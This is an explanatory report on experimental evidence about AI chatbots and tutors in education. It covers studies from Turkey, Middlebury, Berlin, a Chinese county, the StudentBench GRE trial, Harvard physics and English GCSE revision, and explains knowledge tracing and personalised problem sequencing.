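Most students who used the plain chatbot seem to have copied its answers. When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT-4 the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its arithmetic slips lowered students' practice marks about as much as its errors of reasoning did, though high-school students who were following the working would have caught many of those slips. If the chatbot had done harm by teaching students its faulty reasoning, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but the researchers found no sign of this.

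The student from the earlier examples multiplies only the first term when she expands a bracket. If she asks the chatbot to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 and writes down x = 6, she gets the practice mark. When the exam asks her to solve 4(x − 3) = 20 half an hour later, she has still never had to decide what the number outside the bracket multiplies. A classmate with only a textbook may well get the practice problem wrong, but he has a better chance in the exam because he has attempted that step and perhaps looked up the rule.

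Students with the hint-giving assistant sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step. But they didn't learn more than the students who had no AI. One likely reason is that the assistant still did some of the problem-solving for them. Its prompt allowed it to include the next step in a hint and required it to mark answers right or wrong. A student could therefore finish a problem without ever choosing the method herself, which she would have to do in the exam.

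Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the assistant thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. A school that judged either tool by a student survey would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### The assistance dilemma

Researchers who design tutoring software call the problem of how much help to give a student the assistance dilemma. A student who gets too little help wastes time or practises a mistake until it becomes a habit, while one who gets too much stops making the effort that would have taught her something. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, describes the danger of too much help as bypassing the struggle needed to acquire a skill.

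Too little help can also limit learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people practising algebra or statistics to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant.

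No fixed amount of help suits every student. A beginner who has never seen a bracket expanded may learn more from reading a complete solution than from twenty minutes of guessing. A week later, reading the same solution would let her skip the step she needs to practise. The prompt in Turkey therefore had the AI tutor start with very little information and give more if the student still struggled, as a sensible human tutor would. But a student who only wants the answer can easily get more help by typing that she is stuck.

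### Two experiments in which AI helped

In two experiments, university students with free access to a chatbot learned more than those without one, so free access does not always lead students to copy.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on the screen. The other group could use the web and the library but not AI. Both groups then took a short multiple-choice test without help.

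Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 SD. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the third or so of them who never used the chatbot they were given. On a longer test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead, which was also 0.27 SD because scores on that test were less spread out.

Some of the first gain may be due to cheating. About 17 percent of students with AI access broke the rules during the first test, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the gain.

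The essays changed little while students had AI. A week later, all the students wrote a second essay without it, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.30 SD higher for clarity and 0.26 SD higher for relevance. The difference in overall quality, 0.20 SD, could be due to chance.

Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by what they had asked for. About half had mainly asked for explanations, and about a third had mainly had the chatbot write for them. Those who had it write for them produced much better first essays than students without AI, by 0.54 SD, but that advantage had disappeared a week later. On the second test, both groups scored higher than students without AI, by 0.29 SD for those who asked for explanations and 0.19 SD for those who had text written, but neither lead was statistically reliable. The students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations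 may have been more interested.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. Some had only the text, while others also had an AI tutor, based on GPT-4, that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer from the course material. On a test immediately afterwards, students with the tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without.

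Students who had the tutor from the start gained 0.34 SD, while those who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13 SD, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected reading alone first to work best. The difference between the two groups also narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result is weak evidence that waiting harms learning, but better evidence that early access doesn't have to harm it. Students with the tutor from the start used it sparingly at first and more as they read on, whereas those who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as it opened.

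However, the Berlin students without a tutor could not take notes, highlight the text or look anything up, and nobody could finish early. Many students revising at home would do at least one of those things, so the tutor's advantage over ordinary revision may be smaller than 0.23 SD.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

These experiments lasted hours, whereas Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months, while the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80 percent. The July 2026 press reports of higher homework marks and lower exam marks, including Rogelberg (2026) in Fortune, were based on this working paper. The Centre for Economic Policy Research has also issued it as a discussion paper.

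These students chose their own AI tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, rather than being randomly assigned to use AI. In June 2025 they reported the month they had started. The researchers compared how each user's marks changed after that month with how the marks of students who never used AI changed over the same period. For example, if users' marks fell from 100 to 82 while non-users' marks rose from 100 to 102, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20, which is the users' fall of 18 plus the rise of 2 that they missed. The method assumes that the two groups' marks would have moved together without AI. Before the users started, the two groups' marks were nearly identical and did move together.

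Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18 percent higher and the time they spent on each assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Exam marks were 5 percent lower among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week, and 30 percent lower among those who reported five hours or more.

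Most users seem to have had the chatbot do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished assignments faster than the quickest students who didn't use it. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. Strömberg and colleagues infer that AI cut the time users spent learning without making that time less productive.

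*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the education newsletter Cognitive Resonance, objects that these careful users gained nothing from AI either, and that hardly any kept spending long hours on homework. Strömberg told its author that only four users still spent more than 65 minutes on homework after five months. The objection is fair. The comparison is also weak because students who keep working hard when a chatbot could do the work probably differ from the rest in other ways. But the essay wrongly claims that half of all students had outsourced their homework completely. The 50 percent in the working paper is a share of AI users with more than five months' experience.

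### How far to trust the Chinese figures

A 20 percent drop in average exam marks equals 1.4 SD here. In *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's work on human capital, calls this "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. The figure is this large partly because marks averaged over seven to nine subjects have a smaller SD than marks in one subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues point out that this percentage is close to the Turkish result. In standard deviations, the loss is still about four times as large.

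Demombynes also suggests that something else, such as parents moving away for work, might have both lowered students' marks and led them to use AI. The researchers reply that marks rarely fall sharply for other reasons. Only five students who weren't using AI saw their average fall by more than 20 percent over six months. Family troubles are therefore very unlikely to explain most of the drop, and Demombynes himself expects they played a very minor part.

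The size of the effect is still hard to explain. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, only 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. Homework may contribute more to learning than its share of study time suggests, since psychologists have found that practising from memory is one of the best ways to learn. Students who outsource weekend assignments probably also outsource smaller weekday tasks. Strömberg and colleagues offer both explanations, but their data do not show how much either contributes.

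The results for the high-school and college entrance exams are weaker. The widely reported losses of 24 and 18 percent apply only to students who said they had started using AI at least two years before June 2025. Few students were using it that early, and Doubao, one of the county's most popular tools, did not launch until August 2023. Some said they had started in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so either they had unusual access to early tools or some of them misremembered. The average loss across all users was about 7 percent on both exams. This figure is more cautious, but it may understate the eventual loss because many users had started only months before.

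### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares the four studies. The results are for tests that students took without AI.

| Study | Students | Work done with AI | Period of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish, grades 9 to 11 | Mathematics practice | Four lessons | −0.2 SD with a plain chatbot, no change with hints |
| Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | Reading and an essay | 35 minutes | +0.27 SD |
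| Fischer and colleagues | University students in Berlin | Reading a textbook | 25 minutes | +0.23 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese, grades 7 to 12 | Homework, with tools they chose | Up to 30 months | −0.84 SD in mathematics |

Whether students know more once the AI is taken away may depend on the kind of work they used it for. A chatbot can do the practice problems a student needs to do herself, but its explanations may help her understand a new topic she is reading about. Contractor and Reyes find a similar pattern in 13 other randomised experiments, which showed an average gain of 0.18 SD. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach.

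Students can also have AI do their work in subjects other than mathematics. In China, the largest losses were in social sciences such as politics and geography, at 27 percent on average, and the smallest were in Chinese, at 9 percent. All these subjects have homework that a chatbot can complete. The Berlin students had no work to hand in, so they could not use the tutor to complete it for them.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the effect did not differ significantly between problem-solving and acquiring knowledge, or between short and long periods of use. This counts somewhat against the explanation. But an average across studies of university students can't show what happens when teenagers choose their own tools, and meta-analyses in this field need checking. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado,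 reports that discrepancies in the analysis led a journal to retract a meta-analysis that pooled 51 studies and claimed large gains from ChatGPT.

Stakes explain only part of the difference between these results. They could explain the contrast between Turkey and Berlin, because the Turkish students earned marks for practice as well as for the exam, which gave them a reason to copy, while the Berlin students earned money only for the tests and for guessing their scores. But students at Middlebury could win prizes for a good essay, which the chatbot could have written, and they still learned more with AI. In China, users fell behind even though the entrance exams decide where students go to school and college.

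Age may matter, since both losses were among schoolchildren and both gains among university students. In the Chinese data, users in lower secondary school lost 24 percent and those in upper secondary lost 17 percent. But teachers there said that older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly, so supervision could explain the difference. There is no consistent pattern by ability. The strongest students lost the most in China, the weakest gained the least at Middlebury, and those who knew less at the start gained more in Berlin.

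Short exposure alone cannot explain the gains, because the Turkish students did worse after a single lesson. Longer use does seem to make losses worse. In China the fall in monthly exam marks was small at first and grew for about six months, as students became quicker at outsourcing their work and gaps in their knowledge built up. Contractor and Reyes retested students after a week and found that they remembered what they had learned in one session, but the study did not test the effect of using a chatbot for every assignment in a term. There is also some sign of adaptation, as the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, although the doubts about early starting dates apply here too.

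The explanation that fits best is that AI's effect depended on what students would otherwise have done. At Middlebury and in Berlin the session had a fixed length, so AI could change how students spent their time but gave them little reason to stop early. Middlebury students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. The Chinese students could stop working as soon as the chatbot had finished. Contractor and Reyes cite the possibility of stopping early as a reason their Middlebury result may not hold wherever students use AI. In Turkey the lesson also had a fixed length, but the chatbot replaced the practice itself. In China and Turkey, where AI did harm, students gave up work that would have prepared them for the exam. None of the four studies varied the task and access to AI together, so this explanation remains an inference from very different groups of students.

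The evidence suggests a limit to what better instructions for the chatbot can achieve. In Turkey, students using the assistant that gave hints avoided the loss, but they were in a classroom where a teacher and a member of staff made sure they opened nothing else. Strömberg and colleagues note that free or cheap tutoring tools were also available in China, but most students used general chatbots that gave them the answers. Advice on how to study with AI might persuade some of them to change.

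## Does an AI tutor teach as much as a human tutor or a taught class?

In an hour of preparation for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools, AI tutors taught students about as much as expert human tutors did. This is the main result of StudentBench, which Northcutt and colleagues ran with 2,383 participants in the summer of 2026. Other trials have compared an AI tutor with a university physics class and with English pupils' revision for their science exams.

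### An hour of GRE preparation

Handshake AI, part of a jobs platform for students, funded StudentBench and invited about 70,000 of the platform's users. Participants were adults with a median age of 21, and they received $50 for finishing a session, regardless of score. Each took a 27-question test in quantitative or verbal reasoning, reviewed the mistakes for about five minutes, and spent an hour on an activity the researchers had assigned. They then took a second test without help, with new questions that matched the first in topic, format and difficulty. About half the students took the two tests in the opposite order, in case one was harder.

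The researchers randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or neither. The AI tutors were 13 general chatbots given short instructions and no course files. Each one planned a lesson from the student's mistakes, explained the material in a typed conversation and set practice problems. Nobody checked the messages before students saw them, unlike in the British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), where human tutors supervised the AI. The human tutors, nine for each section of the GRE, taught one-to-one by video call. They had either written GRE questions for the test companies ETS and Kaplan or tutored for the exam for at least five years. Students without a tutor watched educational videos on unrelated subjects.

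Students without a tutor improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had reviewed their mistakes and knew what the test was like. Those with human tutors improved by 14.9 points, and those with AI tutors improved by an average of 12.1 to 16.0 points, depending on the tutor. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points, adjusted for students' starting scores.

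| Comparison | Quantitative | Verbal | Both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor minus no tutor | 6.86 | 5.47 | 6.15 |
| Human tutor minus no tutor | 6.27 | 7.52 | 7.04 |
| AI tutor minus human tutor | 0.88 | −2.19 | −0.58 |

The last row comes from a separate calculation that also adjusts for the order of the tests, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the other two rows.

An advantage of 6.15 points is between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. Starting scores had an SD of about 20 points, so the advantage is roughly 0.3 SD, the same as the usual average for human tutoring programmes. But those programmes lasted for months and often used broader tests, whereas StudentBench tested students immediately, on the same skills that the tutors had just seen them get wrong.

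### What "equivalent" means

An ordinary significance test can show that two tutors differ, but not that they are equally good. For that, researchers use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, and then have to show that the true difference probably lies within it.

Northcutt and colleagues set the equivalence margin at a quarter of the standard deviation of students' gains, which was 4.09 percentage points, or about one question in 27. They ran two tests, one for each direction, to rule out that AI tutoring was worse or better than human tutoring by at least that much. Passing both at the 5 percent level is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval that fits entirely inside the margin, since 5 percent is cut off at each end. The interval for the difference between AI and human tutoring ran from −2.18 to 1.03 percentage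 points, which is within ±4.09, so the result counts as equivalent (p = 0.015).

The margin was generous because human tutoring added only 7.04 points to what students gained without a tutor. With enough participants, an AI tutor that delivered half of that benefit could have passed. The interval is more informative than the pass-or-fail result. If the interval is right, AI tutoring could plausibly have delivered anywhere from about seven tenths of the human tutors' benefit to slightly more than all of it.

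The quantitative section also passed the equivalence test when analysed separately, but the verbal section did not. Its interval ran from −4.31 to −0.07, and the lower end fell outside the verbal margin of 3.89. The whole interval is below zero, which suggests that the human tutors were somewhat better at teaching verbal reasoning, although failing the test doesn't prove that the tutors differ. The study was too small to establish whether the human tutors' advantage was larger in verbal reasoning than in mathematics.

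The paper also reports that in five of seven GRE topics, the best AI tutor for that topic beat the human average. This is weak evidence that AI tutors are better, because the researchers picked the highest of 13 AI averages in each topic after seeing the results. Even if all the tutors were equally good, the highest of 13 averages would usually beat a single human average by chance.

### Very little independent information about human tutors

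StudentBench had 2,139 sessions with AI tutors but only 140 with human tutors, and those 140 were not independent. If one excellent tutor teaches twenty students, we learn a lot about that tutor from their results but little about human tutors in general. The analysis therefore has to group students who shared a tutor. Some students also took both sections with different tutors, which joined those tutors' students into one larger group. This left seven groups, one of which contained 102 of the 140 sessions.

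Degrees of freedom measure how much independent information lies behind an estimate of uncertainty. With 140 unrelated sessions, there would have been over a hundred. The main comparison had 1.59, as if the researchers had calculated the margin of error from two or three observations. A margin based on so little information can easily be far too small or too large. To compensate, the statistical method roughly doubles the width of the interval, and the published interval includes this correction. But the correction is an approximation, and Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain with so few groups.

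The published interval for the difference seems too narrow. It extends 1.6 points on either side of −0.58. The 95 percent interval for the human tutors' average gain runs from 12.4 to 17.3, which corresponds to a 90 percent interval of about 2.1 points on either side. A difference between two averages is normally less certain than either average, but here it appears more certain. Treating every session as independent gives a rough interval of −2.7 to 1.5 for the difference, which is still within the margin but allows for a larger human advantage.

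The researchers' checks mostly support their result. When they dropped the students who had taken both sections, the degrees of freedom rose to 7.44 and the interval, −1.62 to 1.52, barely changed in width. The result also held when they left out each human tutor in turn. However, a simpler analysis that grouped students by tutor, without adjusting for starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either section. The AI and human averages were close, and a large gap is unlikely, but the finding is less precise than the p-value of 0.015 suggests.

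### Did the conversation help, or the practice?

Students with an AI tutor answered an average of 21 practice problems during the hour, while students without a tutor watched videos and answered none. StudentBench had no group that practised alone, so the 6.15 points could come from the tutor's explanations, the practice, or both. A student with a book of GRE questions and worked solutions might have gained much of the same benefit.

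The AI tutors ranged from Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, to the expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. Expert human tutors who compared the models' lesson plans clearly preferred some, especially those from Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Yet students' gains did not differ detectably between the 12 AI tutors used in both sections. This may be because practice mattered more than the quality of the teaching, or because groups of about 160 students were too small to reveal modest differences between tutors. In the quantitative section, students who got ten more practice problems right gained 5.6 points more, after adjustment for their starting scores, though keener students may have both practised more and learned more.

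This uncertainty doesn't undermine the comparison with human tutors, who had the same hour and could also set problems, but it does affect what to expect from better models. The study ended too early to include GPT-6 Astra and other models released around September 2026. They may teach better, but the results give little reason to expect a much larger gain from a more capable model in a single hour.

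The AI tutors also used typed chat, while the human tutors spoke. Speaking is faster, but it leaves the student no text to reread. The human tutors seem to have taught differently too. An automatic search of the transcripts found that they asked the student early on to try a problem in only 10 percent of sessions, compared with at least 59 percent for every AI tutor. The search looked for particular wording that may be more common in typed messages than in speech, so the true gap may be smaller. The results might have been different if the human tutors had typed or the AI tutors had spoken.

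The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions in which students had hardly taken part, but had no matching rule for human sessions, which could have biased the comparison in favor of the AI tutors. When they put nearly all of those sessions back, the estimated gap between AI and human tutoring shrank slightly instead of growing, from −0.58 to −0.43 points.

Handshake AI funded the study, which is a reason to want an independent replication, especially since the paper's title states that the two kinds of tutoring are equivalent. The company has published the anonymised data and the code, so other researchers can at least check the analysis. Nobody tested the students again, so the data can't show whether they remembered anything a month later.

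### What the hour cost

Gemma 4 31B cost under seven cents per session, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the most expensive model, cost $21.24. For the human tutors, Northcutt and colleagues used one test-preparation company's published price of $75 an hour. They divided each cost by the average gain. Each percentage point of gain cost about half a cent with Gemma and $4.81 with a human tutor, a ratio of 918 to one.

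The ratio compares two different kinds of cost. The $75 is the price a customer pays, which has to cover the tutor's wages and the company's overheads. The seven cents covers only the charge for running the model, not the cost of building and maintaining the website, supporting its users, protecting their data and getting students to attend. A school that buys a finished product has to pay for these too.

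The calculation also attributes the whole gain to the tutors, including the 7.8 points that students gained without a tutor. If we count only the additional gain, each percentage point costs a little over one cent with Gemma and about $10.60 with a human tutor, which is still more than 800 times as much.

The claim that Gemma, the cheapest AI tutor, matched the human tutors is less secure. Gemma only narrowly passed its equivalence test, with an interval of −3.93 to 1.75 points. The researchers tested 12 AI tutors separately, without adjusting for the number of tests, and Gemma was one of six that passed. At the low end of its interval, Gemma's benefit would be less than half that of the human tutors.

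The AI tutor is still much cheaper. Even if the full cost of a Gemma session were a hundred times the charge for the model, it would be $6.70, less than a tenth of the human price. For an adult who wants an hour of help with the GRE and will use it, AI is much better value.

### A physics class at Harvard

GRE preparation is individual help. The best-known comparison with a taught lesson comes from Harvard, where Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues tested an AI tutor against their own physics class in autumn 2023. Their paper, "AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning", appeared in Scientific Reports in 2025.

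The trial used a crossover design. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 194 students each had one lesson in class and one at home with the AI, in consecutive weeks. Half started with the class and half with the AI. Because every student learned both ways, a difference in ability between the halves could not by itself produce an advantage for the AI.

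The class was a demanding comparison. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that Kestin doesn't give traditional lectures. His students first work on problems together while he gives feedback, and short explanations come after they have struggled for a while. Physicists call this active learning. In the AI lesson, students did the same activities alone in their rooms, with help from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT.

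Kestin had given the chatbot the correct solution to every problem and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He instructed it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers also worked out the structure of each lesson in advance. The AI therefore delivered the lessons, but physics teachers had already chosen the content, the order and many of the explanations.

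After the lessons, students averaged 4.4 on the test with the AI and 3.6 with the class. The Gazette reported that the AI group's gains were about double. If so, students started at around 2.8 and gained about 1.6 points with the AI and 0.8 in class. Final scores were only 22 percent higher with the AI, but that is still a large difference for one lesson. *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, Liang's blog post about an early version of the paper, reports that students also took less time with the AI, a median of 49 minutes compared with a 60-minute class.

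### Does AI beat the classroom?

The Harvard result is good evidence that students can learn a short, well-defined topic faster from a carefully prepared AI tutor than from a good class. But the trial covered only two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, and tested students at the end of each lesson. It therefore doesn't show whether students who learn a topic from the tutor in 49 minutes remember it as long as students who discuss it with classmates. Kestin said in October 2025 that research on retention was still in progress, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025).

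Unlike the students in class, those with the AI also worked alone, at their own speed, and could ask a question without waiting for anyone else. Miller thinks this helped, because in a class the well-prepared students get bored while others can't keep up. A student at home with the same problems and Kestin's written solutions would have had some of these advantages too. Because the trial had only two conditions, it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of studying alone with good materials.

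Talking with an AI tutor can help students learn more than reading alone, but it doesn't always. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, cites a 2024 experiment with a tutor called Ruffle&Riley. Students were more engaged with the tutor than with reading, but it gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. In Berlin, by contrast, Fischer and colleagues found that students with an AI tutor learned more than those who only read.

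Kestin also built the tutor, taught the course and helped to lead the evaluation. He could therefore design an unusually good tutor, but an independent group would need to repeat the trial with other courses and students before universities could expect similar gains. Harvard students are well prepared and used to studying alone, yet the researchers still scheduled each AI lesson and supervised it over Zoom.

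A class has purposes that a short test on fluid flow doesn't measure. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that his students learn a lot by discussing problems in groups, and that he did not see the trial as an argument for replacing human interaction. He would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, so class time could go to harder problems. The University of Virginia commentary *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics* reaches the same conclusion.

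Kestin also doubted that AI was ready for tutoring in the usual sense. He argued that introducing a new topic requires little knowledge of the individual student, whereas helping someone who is stuck may depend on what they already know and which comparison would make sense to them. His tutor seemed to help with basic homework problems but not advanced ones. He was talking about the technology of 2023 and 2024, and StudentBench has since shown that newer models can do well at individual help when they have a full record of the student's mistakes on a test.

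### Revision for school science exams

GRE candidates and Harvard undergraduates are not much like school pupils. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports on trials in English secondary schools of Medly, an AI tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. The evaluators came from WhatWorked Education, and two of them also worked at Durham University. Medly commissioned and paid for the trials.

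Pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15, revised one topic in biology, chemistry or physics that their teacher had already taught. A computer randomly assigned each pupil to use Medly or to revise independently, for about 30 minutes a week over four weeks. Medly gives pupils short lessons, asks for extended written answers and marks them against the exam board's criteria. Pupils in the comparison group could use anything except Medly, and some used BBC Bitesize or other revision websites.

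Both groups then took a five-question test worth 35 marks. After adjustment for earlier scores, pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks and the others 11.39. This intention-to-treat difference of 2.56 marks equals 0.33 SD, with a 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.48. The effect was positive in all three subjects.

However, it includes only pupils who took the final test. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 30.7 percent did not take the final one, including 33.2 percent of the comparison group and 27.7 percent of the Medly group. If those who dropped out of one group were stronger or weaker than those who dropped out of the other, comparing the remaining pupils is no longer fair.

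The unequal losses could have inflated the measured effect. If the Medly group had lost pupils at the same rate as the comparison group, about 25 more would have been missing. If those 25 were the group's highest scorers, removing them would reduce the effect from 0.33 to about 0.18 SD, by a rough calculation that assumes scores followed a bell curve. This would still be a useful gain for two hours of revision. But the calculation adjusts only for how many pupils each group lost. The true effect could be even lower if weak pupils gave up on Medly out of frustration while similar pupils in the comparison group stayed to the end.

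The test also closely resembled Medly's training, which teaches pupils to write exam answers that satisfy a mark scheme. An AI system marked the answers, and teachers then checked the marks and could change them. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that this was no substitute for independent marking by someone who didn't know which group a pupil was in. They call their result provisional and recommend repeating the trial.

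It is also unclear how hard the comparison group worked. Medly recorded every question its users answered, but there is no similar record for pupils who were supposed to spend half an hour with a book or a website. Some of Medly's advantage may have come from giving pupils a definite task each week. A school choosing a revision tool might reasonably count that as a benefit, but it would not show that Medly explains science better than other resources. The trials did not compare Medly with a teacher or a human tutor.

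### How far one good hour goes

In all these trials, other people gave students a time and a reason to work. StudentBench paid people to complete the full hour, and Harvard's staff watched students over Zoom. Medly's pupils had a set activity each week, and four of the six teachers who answered a survey had used the platform during lessons. The results therefore apply to students who have agreed to take part and have a definite task. For them, an hour with an AI tutor can be about as productive as an hour with an expert, at least when the goal is a higher score on a test of known content.

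*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* concludes that there is far less evidence of lasting learning that students can apply elsewhere than of good teaching behaviour or short-term performance. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, note that many earlier studies lasted only hours or weeks.

An experiment described by FutureEd, an American education think tank, shows why a later test can matter. Students practised fractions for 50 minutes, either with ordinary software or with the same software plus an AI tutor. Half of each group also had to answer three questions in a row correctly on any skill where they had made a mistake. On a test a week later, the students who had both the AI tutor and the repetition did best. A good explanation may help a student solve the next problem, but she may need to solve several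 more before she can still use the skill a week later.

A single hour also puts human tutors at a disadvantage, because they have no time to get to know the student. The StudentBench tutors met each student only once, to work through a list of mistakes, whereas Saga's tutors in Chicago had a whole school year with each student. No trial described here has compared an AI tutor working alone with a human tutor over a school year.

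## What does personalisation add?

People use the word "personalisation" for three things a tutor can do: change an explanation that didn't work, choose the next problem to fit what the student can already do, and decide when the student is ready to move on.

A chatbot adapts its explanations by default. To choose problems or set the pace, a program also needs a record of the student's results on earlier problems and a rule for using it.

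### Estimating what a student knows

Designers of intelligent tutoring systems were working on this long before language models. The best-known method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. For each skill, the program keeps an estimate of the probability that the student has learned it, and updates the estimate after every answer. It needs four numbers:

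- *p*, the current probability that the student knows the skill
- *s*, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows it
- *g*, the probability of a lucky guess, meaning a right answer from a student who doesn't
- *t*, the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on one problem

Take the pupil who may or may not know how to expand a bracket, and suppose that *p* is 0.40, *s* is 0.10, *g* is 0.20 and *t* is 0.15. She solves a problem correctly. Either she knew the rule and didn't slip, which had a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or she didn't know it and guessed, which had a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The first possibility makes up 0.36 of the total of 0.48, so the estimate rises to 0.75. In general:

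after a right answer, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer, *q* = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

The program then allows for what she may have learned from the problem itself:

new *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*

This raises the estimate from 0.75 to 0.79. If she had answered wrongly, the estimate would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.08 and then risen to 0.22.

Under a mastery rule, she moves on when the estimate reaches a set level, such as 0.95. A second right answer would raise it from 0.79 to just over 0.95, and she would start the next topic. If she had got the first problem wrong, she would need three right answers in a row, which would raise the estimate from 0.22 to 0.62, then 0.90, then 0.98. A classmate who already knows the rule being taught therefore finishes quickly, while she gets more practice.

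The method depends on students answering by themselves. Suppose the student can get the right answer from a chatbot 90 percent of the time without knowing the rule. The guess probability is then 0.90 instead of 0.20, and a right answer leaves the estimated probability that she knows the rule at 0.40. A program that still used 0.20 would soon mark her as having mastered a skill she had never practised.

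### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing problems for students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. Students watched recorded lectures and then worked through about 15 problems in each of ten modules. They could ask for help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was instructed not to give direct answers.

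The researchers randomly assigned each student to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to a sequence that an algorithm chose as the student went along. Both groups had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of personalising the sequence for students who already have a chatbot, but not the effect of the chatbot itself.

Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly here because students resubmitted their code until it ran correctly, and their first attempt usually failed, often due to a typing error. The researchers instead had a language model read each student's successive versions and count only those that changed the program's logic. This count explained 14 percent of the variation in students' results, compared with 8 percent for the raw number of submissions.

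The algorithm assumes that a student needs fewer serious attempts as she learns, until she reaches a minimum:

new attempts = minimum + (old attempts − minimum) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Difficulty runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one. Suppose a student starts at four attempts, with a minimum of one and a learning speed of 0.2. The formula predicts 3.4 attempts after an easy problem and 2.3 after a very hard one, so the assumption that harder problems teach more is built into the formula. Her learning speed isn't known in advance, so the program estimates it by comparing her with many possible students, based on records of earlier ones, and giving more weight to those whose predicted attempts match hers. It then simulates the next ten problems and picks the difficulty that best fits her predicted progress.

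With these figures, she would get three easy problems, one medium, one hard, and then very hard ones. The fixed sequence in the researchers' simulations began with nine easy problems.

At the end of the course, students sat a paper exam with no devices allowed. Those with personalised sequences averaged 3.6 marks more than the comparison group's 31.8, a difference of 0.15 SD (95 percent interval about 0.02 to 0.28). A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th to the 56th percentile.

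This result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. The researchers excluded 94 who didn't take the exam, 29 whom they suspected of cheating, and 154 in their final year, for whom the algorithm didn't work during the first half of a shortened course. Excluding the final-year students was reasonable, but with them included the effect is 0.11 SD and no longer statistically significant.

### Better-fitted problems or just harder ones?

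Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* says the design isolates the effect of personalised homework, because everything else was the same. But the personalised sequences were also harder on average. A fixed sequence that reached the hard problems sooner might have produced the same gain.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with data from the trial. They rely on an earlier pilot that assigned difficulty at random, in which harder problems did not significantly improve exam scores. That analysis had only 28 students, and its estimate was positive but very uncertain. A better test would give some students a sequence that the algorithm had chosen for somebody else. Those students would face equally hard problems that weren't matched to their own progress.

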